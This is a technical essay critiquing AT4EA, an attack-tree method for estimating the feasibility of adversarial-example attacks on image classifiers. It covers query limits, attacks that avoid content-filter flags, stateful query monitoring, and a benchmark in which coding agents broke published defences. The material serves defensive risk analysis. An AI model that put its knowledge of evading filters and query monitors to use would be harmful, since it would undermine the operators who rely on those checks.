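An analyst could again count the same difficulty twice. If few attackers choose white-box attacks because the model is hard to obtain, that difficulty lowers both the weight and the probability of the step "obtain model information". The analyst could avoid this by asking how many attackers would choose the route if they already had the model, but this is an odd question to put to an expert.

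### How long a difficulty value lasts

RP2 gets a lower frequency value than FGSM because it takes more programming. Coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, can now do much of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how well they do it, by testing whether agents can break published defences against adversarial examples.

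The benchmark contains 75 image classifiers with such defences. 51 use real research code, and 24 come from a self-study course in which known defences were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent can receive the paper, the source code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within the limit. An attack succeeds if it pushes the classifier's accuracy below half of its original value.

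While assembling the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours of work on each they could run the code from only 46, or 22%. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. A patient attacker would spend longer than a few hours, and this code was for defences rather than attacks. Still, the researchers are experts in the field, and their experience suggests that 0.7 was a generous value for experimental code.

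The agents' success rates were:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows are from the March 2025 version. One caption in that version gives 17% instead of 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code. The other two rows are from the July 2025 conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). In the March version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

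None of these percentages is a frequency value, because the agent also fails when its program runs perfectly but the defence is good. The rates therefore mix implementation with effectiveness, which AT4EA is meant to separate. Where the agents got stuck is more informative. Carlini and colleagues had them work in four steps: get the classifier to process an image, make it possible to compute a gradient, run FGSM, and extend FGSM to an iterative attack. On the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 occurred before it could compute a gradient.

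The difficulty therefore lay largely in the target's code. FGSM is one of the easiest attacks, yet the agent managed it on only a quarter of the real defences. AT4EA attaches the frequency value to the method, so FGSM gets 0.9 whether the target is a plain classifier or one with a non-differentiable filter in front of it. To describe difficulty accurately, an analyst needs a value for each pair of method and target, just as for error rates.

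The July 2025 scores seem to be the latest published for this benchmark, and they are probably well out of date. Old software was one obstacle in the March version. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 does not have. Agents have since become much better at running other people's research code. CORE-Bench, a separate benchmark, asks them to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and its hardest level tests dependency management among other skills (*CORE-Bench Hard*). In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved by Claude Opus 4.5 with the coding tool Claude Code, according to *Insights*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. By June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) were using it in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* as a case study of what to do with a benchmark after its scores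 have reached the ceiling.

This evidence is indirect, since reproducing a paper doesn't require defeating a defence. But agents have also begun to design attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an agent wrote white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing ones, although the attacks targeted language models rather than image classifiers.

If agents make every method easy to implement, all frequency values move towards 1. In the three-scenario example, setting them to 1 raises the sticker scenario from 0.0028 to 0.0040, level with the proxy scenario, and the root from 0.00471 to 0.00532. The root rises by only 13% because the original frequency values were already high. If RP2 had started at 0.1, a plausible value for an attacker with no training in machine learning, the value of its scenario would have risen tenfold.

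Easier implementation would also change other inputs. An attacker who used to avoid RP2 because of the programming might now choose stickers, which would shift the weights. Values for conventional steps can become outdated for the same reason. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes agents that can attack ordinary software flaws, and crime reports from before such agents existed may understate how easily someone can now break into a camera feed. An analyst should at least record when each value was set and which tools the attacker had.

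### Keeping difficulty separate, or using ranges

An analyst could leave freq out of the attack probability altogether and record difficulty as an attribute of its own. Skill would work, and so would hours of programming. Suppose RP2 takes 80 hours to get running, FGSM on a proxy 10 and SimBA 20 (again invented figures). Without the frequency values, the three scenarios are:

| Scenario | Hours of programming | Chance of success |
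|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 80 | 0.0040 |
| Proxy | 10 | 0.0040 |
| Query | 20 | 0.0062 |

The analyst can discard the sticker scenario, because the proxy attack is as likely to succeed and takes less work. The other two scenarios form a Pareto front. If the analyst expects attackers to give up after 15 hours, the relevant value is 0.0040, and for more persistent attackers it is 0.0062. When a new coding agent appears, the analyst revises the hours but not the error rates. In AT4EA, the same revision would change the attack probability, so a reader comparing this year's figure with last year's could not tell whether the classifier had become weaker or the programming easier.

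The drawback is that the root no longer has the single number that Yamaguchi and Aoki use to rank defences. The OR nodes would also have to send a Pareto front up the tree instead of a weighted sum, because averaging a 10-hour attack and a 20-hour attack gives a 15-hour attack that doesn't exist. The front also accounts for attackers switching methods, since if the manufacturer blocks the query route, the proxy attack stays on the front with its value unchanged.

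Someone who keeps the AT4EA formulas can at least enter ranges instead of single values. Raising an error rate, frequency value or step probability never lowers any value in the tree, so running the calculation once with all the low ends and once with all the high ends gives the range at the root. If the frequency value is between 0.3 and 0.95 for RP2 and between 0.8 and 1 for the library methods, and the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the root lies between 0.0041 and 0.0053.

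The weights need separate treatment because they must add up to 1, so they cannot all be high at once. If the analyst knows nothing about them, the root can be anywhere from the lowest scenario value, 0.0012, to the highest, 0.0062. If the weights are known, but the probability of each list of conventional steps could be three times lower or higher than assumed, the range is 0.0014 to 0.016. Of the three sources of doubt, the difficulty of implementing the methods matters least in this example, even with a range as wide as 0.3 to 0.95 for RP2. An analyst with a day to improve the estimate should probably use it to find out how hard it is to obtain the car's model or get into its camera feed.

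## Counting the queries an attack needs

Besides the attack probability, AT4EA computes the smallest number of queries a black-box attack on the system needs. Yamaguchi and Aoki use this number to decide how many queries a system should allow.

Queries are a natural unit for measuring a black-box attack because the attacker can learn about the model only by sending them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial filter for explicit images that charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Attackers now need far fewer queries, and 100 queries cost ten cents at $0.001 each, the lowest price that *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives for commercial face recognition. The risk of detection probably matters more than the money, and *Query-limited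 Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) already treated it as part of the cost of a query. The defender can also count queries, but cannot see how many hours the attacker spent programming.

### The minimum-query formulas

The calculation again runs from the leaves up:

| Node | Minimum queries |
|---|---|
| Method | queries needed to generate the adversarial example |
| List of methods | minimum over the methods |
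| Conventional step | queries needed for the step, often 0 |
| List of conventional steps | sum over the steps |
| Scenario | list of methods + list of conventional steps |
| Attribute node or root | minimum over all children |

These are the usual rules for cost, and they do not use the edge weights. Yamaguchi and Aoki take the minimum because they assume a black-box attacker prefers to send as few queries as possible. They exclude all branches below a "white-box" node because white-box methods generate adversarial examples without queries, so a single such branch could reduce the minimum for the whole tree to zero.

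The query counts for the three stop sign scenarios are again invented. In the proxy scenario, the attacker sends 50 queries to find out which classes the classifier can return, then runs FGSM on the proxy without further queries. In the query scenario, gaining access takes 10 queries and SimBA takes 100.

| Scenario | Method | Conventional steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker (white-box) | – | – | – |
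| Proxy | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Query | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The minimum at the root is 50.

Yamaguchi and Aoki got the same minimum for their classifier of shop items, also from a proxy attacker who explores the output classes. For road signs, they got 215. They don't explain either number, but the datasets have 10 and 43 classes, so both minimums are exactly five queries per class. They probably assumed this figure rather than measuring how many queries a proxy attacker needs.

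### A limit set from the minimum

Yamaguchi and Aoki use the minimum as a query limit. The system blocks any account that exceeds it, and the analyst assigns an attack probability of zero to every method that needs more queries. In the example, the limit is 50. SimBA needs 100 queries, so its attack probability drops to zero, while that of FGSM on the proxy stays the same. Of the four defences they tested, this one lowered the attack probability the most, but it has several problems.

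The limit can never stop the attack that needs the fewest queries, because it allows exactly that many. A limit of 49 would stop the proxy attacker in the example only if they need all 50 queries, and they may not need any. The classes of road signs are public knowledge, and an online shop lists its product categories on its website. If an attacker can train the proxy without querying the target, the minimum is zero and the rule would block every customer. Such attacks are common. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) notes that most black-box methods for attacking models that process both images and text don't query the final target at all.

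The rule also compares the limit with the method's own queries instead of the scenario's total. If the limit is 50 queries, a method that needs 45 would keep its value, even though the attacker needs another 10 to gain access and would exceed the limit. Using the total is an easy fix.

A more serious problem is that the minimum does not reflect how often the attack with the fewest queries succeeds. If one attack needed a single query but worked only once in a thousand attempts, the minimum for the whole tree would still be 1. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's example tree, the query attack with SimBA is the most successful scenario, but the proxy attack sets the minimum.

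A proxy attacker sends the 50 queries only once, so the comparison also depends on the number of images. For twenty images, the proxy attack still needs 50 queries, while SimBA needs about 10 + 20 × 100 = 2,010. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) combines the two approaches and finds that this greatly lowers the average number of queries. An attacker with a fixed number of queries can also produce more adversarial examples by starting with the most promising images. AT4EA has no obvious place for a combined attack because it puts proxy and query attacks in separate branches.

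A query limit makes sense only for some systems. An online service can block an account after 50 queries, but a car's camera that takes 30 pictures a second sends its classifier 50 pictures in less than two seconds.

### Success as a function of queries

The rule treats a method as useless below a certain number of queries and fully effective above it. But Yamaguchi and Aoki report an attack probability of 0.56 for SimBA with 100 queries, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.62. SimBA therefore fails on some images even with 100 queries and presumably succeeds on others with far fewer.

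Recent measurements show how much this matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) tested three query-based methods on 9,498 small photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. RIBA is their own method, and Square Attack changes random squares in the image. The averages and medians cover only successful attacks:

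| Method | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

RIBA fooled the classifier on every image, and half of the images took 50 queries or fewer. With a limit of 50 queries, its success rate would be about 50%. An analyst who entered the average of 107 queries in the tree and applied Yamaguchi and Aoki's rule would put the success rate at zero.

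A curve of success against queries avoids this mistake. Let S(q) be the share of test images that a method fools with at most q queries. If the system allows L queries and the conventional steps use k of them, the method's error rate is S(L − k). In the stop-sign example, k is 10 for the query scenario. With an invented curve for SimBA that passes through 0.62 at 100 queries, and the other values from the earlier calculation of the attack probability, the scenarios have these values:

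| Queries allowed | SimBA's error rate | Query scenario | Proxy scenario | Sticker scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.00135 | 0 | 0.0028 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.0027 | 0.0036 | 0.0028 |
| 110 | 0.62 | 0.00558 | 0.0036 | 0.0028 |
| 510 | 0.95 | 0.00855 | 0.0036 | 0.0028 |

With a limit of 50 and the original weights, the root is 0.00298, 37% below the 0.00471 for 110 queries. Setting SimBA to zero would give the 71% reduction calculated earlier. No limit can bring the attacker's best option below 0.0028, because the sticker attack needs no queries. A manufacturer could compare each row of the table with the number of ordinary customers that the limit would block.

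The best method can also change with the query limit. On a larger classifier, Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed fewer queries than RIBA for most images, with a median of 31 against 66. On the 5% of images that were hardest for each method, RIBA needed fewer, with a median of 1,484 against 2,442. An analyst who takes the maximum over a list of methods therefore has to do so separately for each limit. *GRAPE* (2026) recommends reporting success curves for a similar reason, since time or price may restrict how many queries an attacker can send.

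Averages are harder to interpret because researchers treat failed attacks differently. Krone and colleagues leave them out, whereas *STROKE* (2026) counts each one as if it had succeeded at the query limit. Leaving them out can make a better method look worse. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) modified a version of Square Attack so that it soon commits to one wrong label. Its success rate on one classifier rose from 85% to 98%, but the median query count for successful attacks also rose, from 335 to 756. The modified attack succeeded on difficult images where the original had always failed, and these took many queries.

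Tariolle and Yger's results for an adversarially trained classifier suggest that some query limits would achieve little. Of 50 images, 21 or 22 resisted the attack to the end, and only 9 or 10 took between 100 and 5,000 queries. The attack succeeded on most of the others in under 100. Lowering the limit from 5,000 to 100 would protect at most ten more images, so a useful limit would have to be below 100. The sample is small, but this effect is visible only in the full curve.

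An analyst could also calculate a curve for the root as a Pareto front, with queries as the cost. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) solves a related problem, finding the greatest damage an attacker can do with a given budget.

### When some queries cost more than others

AT4EA counts every query equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this is wrong for systems that filter out harmful content. If a filter recognises an upload as forbidden, the platform may suspend the account, while an accepted upload costs the attacker almost nothing. They propose this formula:

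cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the filter classifies as forbidden. Every query costs c₀, and a flagged one costs an additional c_flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. In the five existing attack methods they examined, 50% to 84% of the queries were flagged.

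They also tested an existing method and their own variant of it on a commercial image filter. The existing method needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the variant needed 311, 79 of them flagged. AT4EA would rank the existing method first because it needs fewer queries. But if every query counts as 1 (c₀) and each flagged query adds 1,000 (c_flagged), the weighted total is 172,225 for the existing method and 79,311 for the variant. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 25 accounts for the existing method and 12 for the variant.

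Avoiding flagged queries is not always worthwhile, however. Another of their variants reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but raised the number of unflagged ones from 799 to over a million. The trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. That ratio is well within the range of their estimate, so it is unclear which version is cheaper. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) make the same point in *Rewriting the Budget* with the posting limits on X. An attacker might lose ten accounts by making a hundred flagged posts, but would need about 400 accounts, at 2,400 posts a day each, to make a million unflagged ones. Their method adapts to any cost ratio and improves on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

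Even the reduced numbers may be too high for a real attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion attacks, considers a few hundred flagged queries more than enough to alert a defender.

An analyst can weight flagged queries differently from other queries in an attack tree by giving each leaf two counts, one for all queries and one for flagged queries, and choosing the relative weight before taking any minimum. For Yamaguchi and Aoki's three systems, weighting all queries equally is a reasonable simplification, because no label for a road sign, a chest X-ray or a shop item is forbidden.

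### Query-efficient attacks and query monitoring today

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries per image for targeted attacks on a 1,000-class classifier. They reported that earlier methods needed on the order of millions. Two years later, researchers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image, and *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) still described success with fewer than 1,000 as an open question.

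*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a 97.79% success rate on one classifier, with an average of 2.19 queries, where an older method needed 207. A limit of 50 queries would hardly affect such an attack. These are the developers' own figures, and results vary a lot between models. On another classifier, the same method succeeded in only 64% of targeted attacks and averaged 60 queries.

More queries don't always help the attacker. When Krone and colleagues ran RIBA against one of the most robust publicly ranked classifiers, the attack succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, even with up to 10,000 queries per image. A strong white-box method also succeeded on 18.

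Besides counting queries, defenders can look for patterns in them. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) search for groups of similar queries, then check how the model's confidence scores change from one query to the next. During an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, which leaves a pattern in the scores. Images from a surveillance camera also resemble one another but lack this pattern. In tests with four well-known attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack, the detection rate reached 100%. At most 6% of harmless query sequences caused a false alarm, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

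Monitoring cannot stop every attack, since attackers may adapt to it and some never query the target. An analyst could multiply the value of the query scenario in the tree by the share of attacks that monitoring misses. If monitoring missed 3% of them, the value would fall from 0.00558 to about 0.00017. This reduction would not require a query limit, which would also block customers who simply send many queries.

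## What the test on three image classifiers found

Yamaguchi and Aoki tested AT4EA on three image classifiers they had trained themselves. They wanted to see whether the same procedure could produce trees for different systems, and whether the attack probability could help an analyst choose between defences.

The classifiers use public datasets, and each has a different attacker:

- The road-sign classifier uses GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. The attacker wants it to misread a stop sign, which puts people in danger.
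- The X-ray classifier decides whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The attacker wants wrong diagnoses, to make the company that supplies the classifier look unreliable.
- The shop classifier uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The attacker wants it to put items in the wrong class, as a way of getting poisoned data into the system.

For each system, Yamaguchi and Aoki built a tree, measured the methods' error rates on 50 test images and calculated the values at the root. The X-ray and shop trees share a matrix of eleven methods from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, while the road-sign tree has its own matrix of four. They measured only the error rates and chose the frequency values, the edge weights and the probabilities of the conventional steps, which all lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

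| | Road signs | Chest X-rays | Shop items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| Method nodes | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Conventional steps | 23 | 28 | 18 |
| Attack probability | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Minimum queries | 215 | 10 | 50 |

If the classes are "pneumonia" and "normal", the minimum for X-rays comes to five queries per class, the same as for the other two systems.

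### Why the three systems differ

Yamaguchi and Aoki interpret the attack probability as a measure of a system's vulnerability. By that measure, the shop classifier is about 20 times as vulnerable as the road-sign classifier and 122 times as vulnerable as the X-ray classifier.

The measured error rates can hardly account for a factor of 122. With 50 images, the lowest error rate above zero is 2%, so a method that causes any errors scores at least 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. The highest possible score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, about 64 times as much. Error rates could produce a larger gap only if every method in some of the lists failed on all 50 images.

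The assigned values can easily produce such a difference. If an analyst gives each of a scenario's three conventional steps a probability of 0.1 in one system and 0.02 in another, the results differ by a factor of 125, although both values are within the range that Yamaguchi and Aoki used. Values of 0.08 and 0.03 are enough to produce the gap between shop items and road signs.

The shop tree averages 3.6 steps per scenario, slightly more than the trees for X-rays (3.5) and road signs (3.3). Its high value must therefore come from the probabilities of the steps, from one or two scenarios with few steps, or from the edge weights. The paper gives only the range for the step probabilities, and according to the paper, the weights above the attacker's knowledge depend on the system. The ranking may still be right, since anyone can probably send pictures to an online shop and few people can send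 X-rays to a hospital, but the analysts would have put that judgement into the tree themselves.

### Four defences for the shop classifier

Yamaguchi and Aoki then compared four defences on the shop classifier:

- Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so they measured all the error rates again.
- Harder proxy training leaves the attacker with only half of the dataset for training a proxy model. They measured the error rates of the proxy attacks again.
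- Harder query access halves the probability of the step "query model access".
- The query limit blocks any account that sends more than 50 queries, the minimum from the tree.

The results are below in units of 10⁻⁵, so the original 1.05 × 10⁻³ appears as 105:

| Defence | On its own | With the query limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 2.79 |
| Adversarial training | 158 | 1.31 |
| Harder proxy training | 104 | 2.77 |
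| Harder query access | 53.8 | 2.77 |

The query limit is by far the best single defence. Combined with adversarial training, it reduces the attack probability to about an eightieth of its original value. Without the limit, adversarial training raises the attack probability. Even when it is combined with harder query access, the result is 79.5, higher than with harder query access alone.

Only adversarial training and harder proxy training required new experiments. For the other two defenses, Yamaguchi and Aoki changed numbers in the tree and recalculated. When they halved the probability of gaining query access, the attack probability fell by about half, so nearly all of it must depend on that step. The calculation doesn't show how a shop could make query access twice as hard, or whether that is possible.

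Making the proxy harder to train seems to have almost no effect. The small drop from 105 to 104 is mostly rounding, because the same defence lowers the value by only 0.02 when the query limit is in place. One reason may be that Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, and half of them could still be plenty to train a good proxy.

### Why adversarial training hurts and then helps

All the query-based methods need more than 50 queries, so the query limit removes their whole contribution. Whatever remains comes from white-box and proxy attacks. Subtracting one figure from the other splits the attack probability into two parts:

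| | Query attacks | White-box and proxy attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 102.2 | 2.79 | 105 |
| After adversarial training | 156.7 | 1.31 | 158 |

Adversarial training cuts the white-box and proxy part of the total by 53% but raises the query part by 53%, because one query-based method had a higher error rate on the retrained classifier. The total rises because the query part starts out about 37 times as large. When a query limit has removed the query part, adversarial training lowers the total.

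Yamaguchi and Aoki write that adversarial training prevented the white-box attacks and reduced most of the proxy attacks' error rates to zero. Yet 47% of the white-box and proxy part remains. At least one of these methods must have kept working, and one is enough to make its list's value nonzero, because that value is the maximum over the list's methods.

They don't explain why a query-based method became more successful. The training may have made the gradient less useful to an attacker without making the classifier much more robust, as in seven of the nine ICLR defences mentioned earlier. Methods that follow the gradient would then fail, while a method that uses only the outputs would still work. This seems more likely than the retrained classifier simply making more mistakes on ordinary pictures, because those mistakes would also have counted in the proxy attacks, where most error rates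 were zero.

If so, the value of 1.31 for the best combination is too low. An attacker who has the model can run SimBA or any other query-based method on their own copy, without the shop's query limit. The error rate in a white-box list should therefore never be lower than that of the best query-based method. AT4EA doesn't ensure this because it puts only methods with the attribute "white-box" in that list.

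The benefit of combining the two defences also depends on the assumption that query-based methods achieve nothing with 50 queries. Suppose instead that these methods keep some share of their error rate under the limit, and that the share is the same for both classifiers:

| Share kept with 50 queries | Query limit alone | Query limit and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.79 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
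| 10% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 53.9 | 79.7 |

If more than about 3% of successful attacks finish within the 50-query limit, adversarial training makes the system look worse again. The true share for these methods is unknown, but SimBA reached its value of 0.56 with only 100 queries, so more than 3% of its successful attacks probably finished within 50. The share might also differ between the classifiers, since an adversarially trained one could take more queries to fool.

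The result for the query limit itself is more robust. The limit works better than making query access harder, as long as it removes more than half of the query-based methods' success.

### How much 50 images can show

SimBA's value of 0.56 fits an error rate of 62%, or 31 of the 50 images, if its frequency value was 0.9. A frequency value of 0.7 and 40 images would also give 0.56, but Yamaguchi and Aoki use 0.9 for SimBA in a worked example. With 31 errors in 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 48% to 74%. If SimBA determines the query part, this uncertainty alone means the shop classifier's attack probability could be anywhere from 82 to 125 × 10⁻⁵.

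Taking the highest of several measured error rates biases the result upward. If five methods all had a true error rate of 60%, and the researcher measured each on a separate set of 50 images, the highest of the five results would average about 68%. The bias is probably smaller here, because all the methods ran on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones.

Some of the results are too large to be sampling error. An increase of 53% from 31 images means the method fooled the retrained classifier on about 47. The interval for 47 out of 50 is 84% to 98%, which doesn't overlap with the one for 31, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the harm from adversarial training. But Yamaguchi and Aoki report only one result for each kind of classifier, and a second training run could give a different result.

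A larger test would have taken little compute. About 360 of Fashion-MNIST's 10,000 test images would be enough to narrow SimBA's interval to five percentage points either way. At 100 queries each, that means 36,000 runs of a small classifier. Still, an error of a fifth or a quarter matters little when the step probabilities can change the result a hundredfold.

### The defences under other weights

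Query attacks had a weight of 0.6 in the branches that include them. Yamaguchi and Aoki don't publish the value of each scenario, but the split into two parts is enough to recalculate the defences with a lower query weight. In the table below, the weight taken from query attacks is divided between white-box and proxy attacks in their original proportion. The results are ranges because branches without query attacks keep their original weights, and the published figures don't show how much these branches contribute.

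| Query weight | No defence | Adversarial training | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 105 | 158 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 54–56 | 80–81 | 2.8–4.9 |
| 0.1 | 20–23 | 27–29 | 2.8–6.3 |

The order of the defences stays the same in every row. Adversarial training on its own would help only if the query weight were below about 0.02 to 0.04. The sizes of the effects are much less stable. With a query weight of 0.1, the limit reduces the attack probability to between a quarter and a seventh, rather than a thirty-seventh.

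The value under the query limit also depends on which attacks the blocked attackers switch to. If they all switch to proxy attacks, the proxy weight rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the value is between 2.8 and 8.4. Even 8.4 is a reduction to about a thirteenth, so the limit remains the best single defence, provided that it stops the query-based methods.

The query part is so dominant mainly because of the conventional steps. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's worked example, a query attack needs one step and a proxy attack needs three. If each step has a probability of at most 0.1, the two extra steps make an attack at least 100 times less likely to succeed. If the shop tree has a similar structure, most defences against white-box or proxy attacks would have looked useless, however well they worked.

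### Publication and code

The paper appeared at PRDC 2023, an IEEE conference on dependable computing in Singapore. PRDC's *Program* (2023) lists the talk for 25 October, in the session on security and safety. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper on pages 46 to 52 of the proceedings (*28th PRDC 2023*, 2023). Yamaguchi and Aoki posted a ten-page version online that December. They put the code for the experiments on GitHub, including the matrix, the scenarios and the trees.

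Public code is useful here because the paper contains at least one arithmetic error. In the worked example, the three branches below the root have values of 0.000216 for proxy attacks, 0.0225 for query attacks and 0.0072 for white-box attacks. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the figure gives 0.00109 for the root, but any assignment of these weights to the branches gives at least 0.0045. If the weights apply in the order listed, the root is 0.01109, so the printed value may have a wrong digit. The numbers for the defences are consistent to within rounding.

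### What the experiments left untested

Yamaguchi and Aoki conclude that their method is effective for evaluating defences. They also consider it versatile because it produced a tree for each of the three systems, but all three were image classifiers, and they leave speech and malware recognition for future work. They report no test with printed stickers or a real camera, so the road-sign result provides little evidence about cars.

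The test did not compare any attack probability with real incidents. Doing so would first require deciding whether 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ means successes per attempt or per attacker, because each would need different data. For the shop classifier, researchers could at least hire a few people to attack a test system and record which routes they choose and how often they succeed. This would also give the edge weights some basis.

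Yamaguchi and Aoki also did not ask several analysts to build a tree for the same system. This test would take little effort and is probably the most important one, because the assigned values affect the result so strongly. If two analysts can arrive at values a hundred times apart for the same shop classifier, the factor of 122 between the shop and X-ray classifiers means very little. The analysts might still agree on the order of the defences, which is the use Yamaguchi and Aoki emphasise most.

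The paper also does not compare AT4EA with a conventional tree, but its published figures allow a small part of that comparison. Query attacks have at most 60% of the total weight and contribute 102.2, so at least one query scenario must have a value of 170 or more. A conventional tree that takes the maximum at OR nodes would therefore give the shop classifier an attack probability of at least 170 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 105 × 10⁻⁵ in AT4EA. If a single query scenario accounts for the whole query part, adversarial training would also raise the conventional tree's figure by 53%, which would again be a reason not to use that defence on its own.

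Yamaguchi and Aoki call the comparison of defences a trade-off, but they compare only attack probabilities. They don't say how much accuracy the classifier lost through adversarial training, or how many ordinary customers send more than 50 pictures. A shop would need both figures before adopting the combination that came out best.

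## Other ways to rate the feasibility of attacks on machine-learning systems

Yamaguchi and Aoki measure error rates on the classifier they are assessing, express the difficulty of a method as a frequency value, and leave the other numbers to the analyst. Some other researchers take success rates from published papers, and some don't use success rates at all. Difficulty can be rated as yes or no, in points, or as a weight, and the values can come from outside experts or from the system's own developers. Because of these differences, two rating methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same attack is feasible.

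### Trees that developers can fill in

An analyst who uses AT4EA has to know enough about machine learning to sort attack methods and measure error rates. Some researchers have tried to build this knowledge into the tree in advance. In *敵対的機械学習のための脅威分析手法の提案* ("Proposal of a threat analysis method for adversarial machine learning"), Morikawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2019) use an attack tree to estimate how likely an attack is, and cover only attacks specific to machine learning to make the estimates easier. The tree can also include intermediate conditions that the attacker achieves on the way to the goal, as in Schneier's trees. One such condition is having built a proxy model, which AT4EA treats as an attribute of the attack. Morikawa and colleagues write that developers without security expertise can estimate risks this way within a few hours, though they call their evaluation preliminary.

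Two members of that team later helped develop the method described in *ASRA-Q* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023), which divides the work between experts and developers. First, a machine-learning security expert works out the conditions each attack method depends on, builds one attack tree per method, and writes a yes/no question for each condition. The developers of a particular system then answer the questions and get the result. The expert prepares the trees once, and any number of development teams can use them.

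For the stop-sign stickers, the questions might look like this:

1. Can outsiders obtain the model, for example from a car they have bought?
2. Is there public data on which they could train a similar model?
3. Can people change what the camera sees without anyone stopping them?

The attack is possible if the third answer is "yes" and at least one of the first two is. This is Schneier's simplest attribute, "possible", with questions as leaves. Developers can see which answers they would have to change to prevent the attack. Encrypting the model in the car, for instance, achieves little as long as anyone can download thousands of photographs of road signs. But yes/no answers don't distinguish an attack that takes a day from one that takes a year, and some questions have no clear answer. If extracting the model from the car takes six months, a developer could reasonably answer the first question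 either way.

Yajima and colleagues asked developers to try the method on systems of their own choice. The developers found some vulnerabilities and gave positive comments in a questionnaire. This suggests that developers can work with the questions, but it is weak evidence that the results are correct. To test whether they are correct, an expert would have to assess the same systems independently and count the vulnerabilities the developers missed.

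*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of attacks and organises its trees by the property that an attack violates: confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. The stickers would come under integrity, since they make the classifier give a wrong answer. The analyst describes the system's architecture, identifies its assets in different operating environments, and evaluates the risk at each node to determine the overall risk. This can be difficult for steps in the middle of a tree, because risk normally combines likelihood with damage and these steps often do no damage of their own, as when an attacker trains a proxy model but has not yet used it.

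### Points for the attacker's effort

Security evaluators have a long-established alternative to probabilities, which is to add up what an attack demands of the attacker. ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation manual for an international scheme that certifies IT products, calls the total the attack potential. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes the same approach as one way to produce a feasibility rating. Its example scale has five factors:

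| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

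The analyst adds the points. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. ISO/IEC 18045 uses nearly the same points but has more levels for time. Its result also describes the attacker instead of the attack, so a total of 17 means the attack requires an attacker with "moderate" potential.

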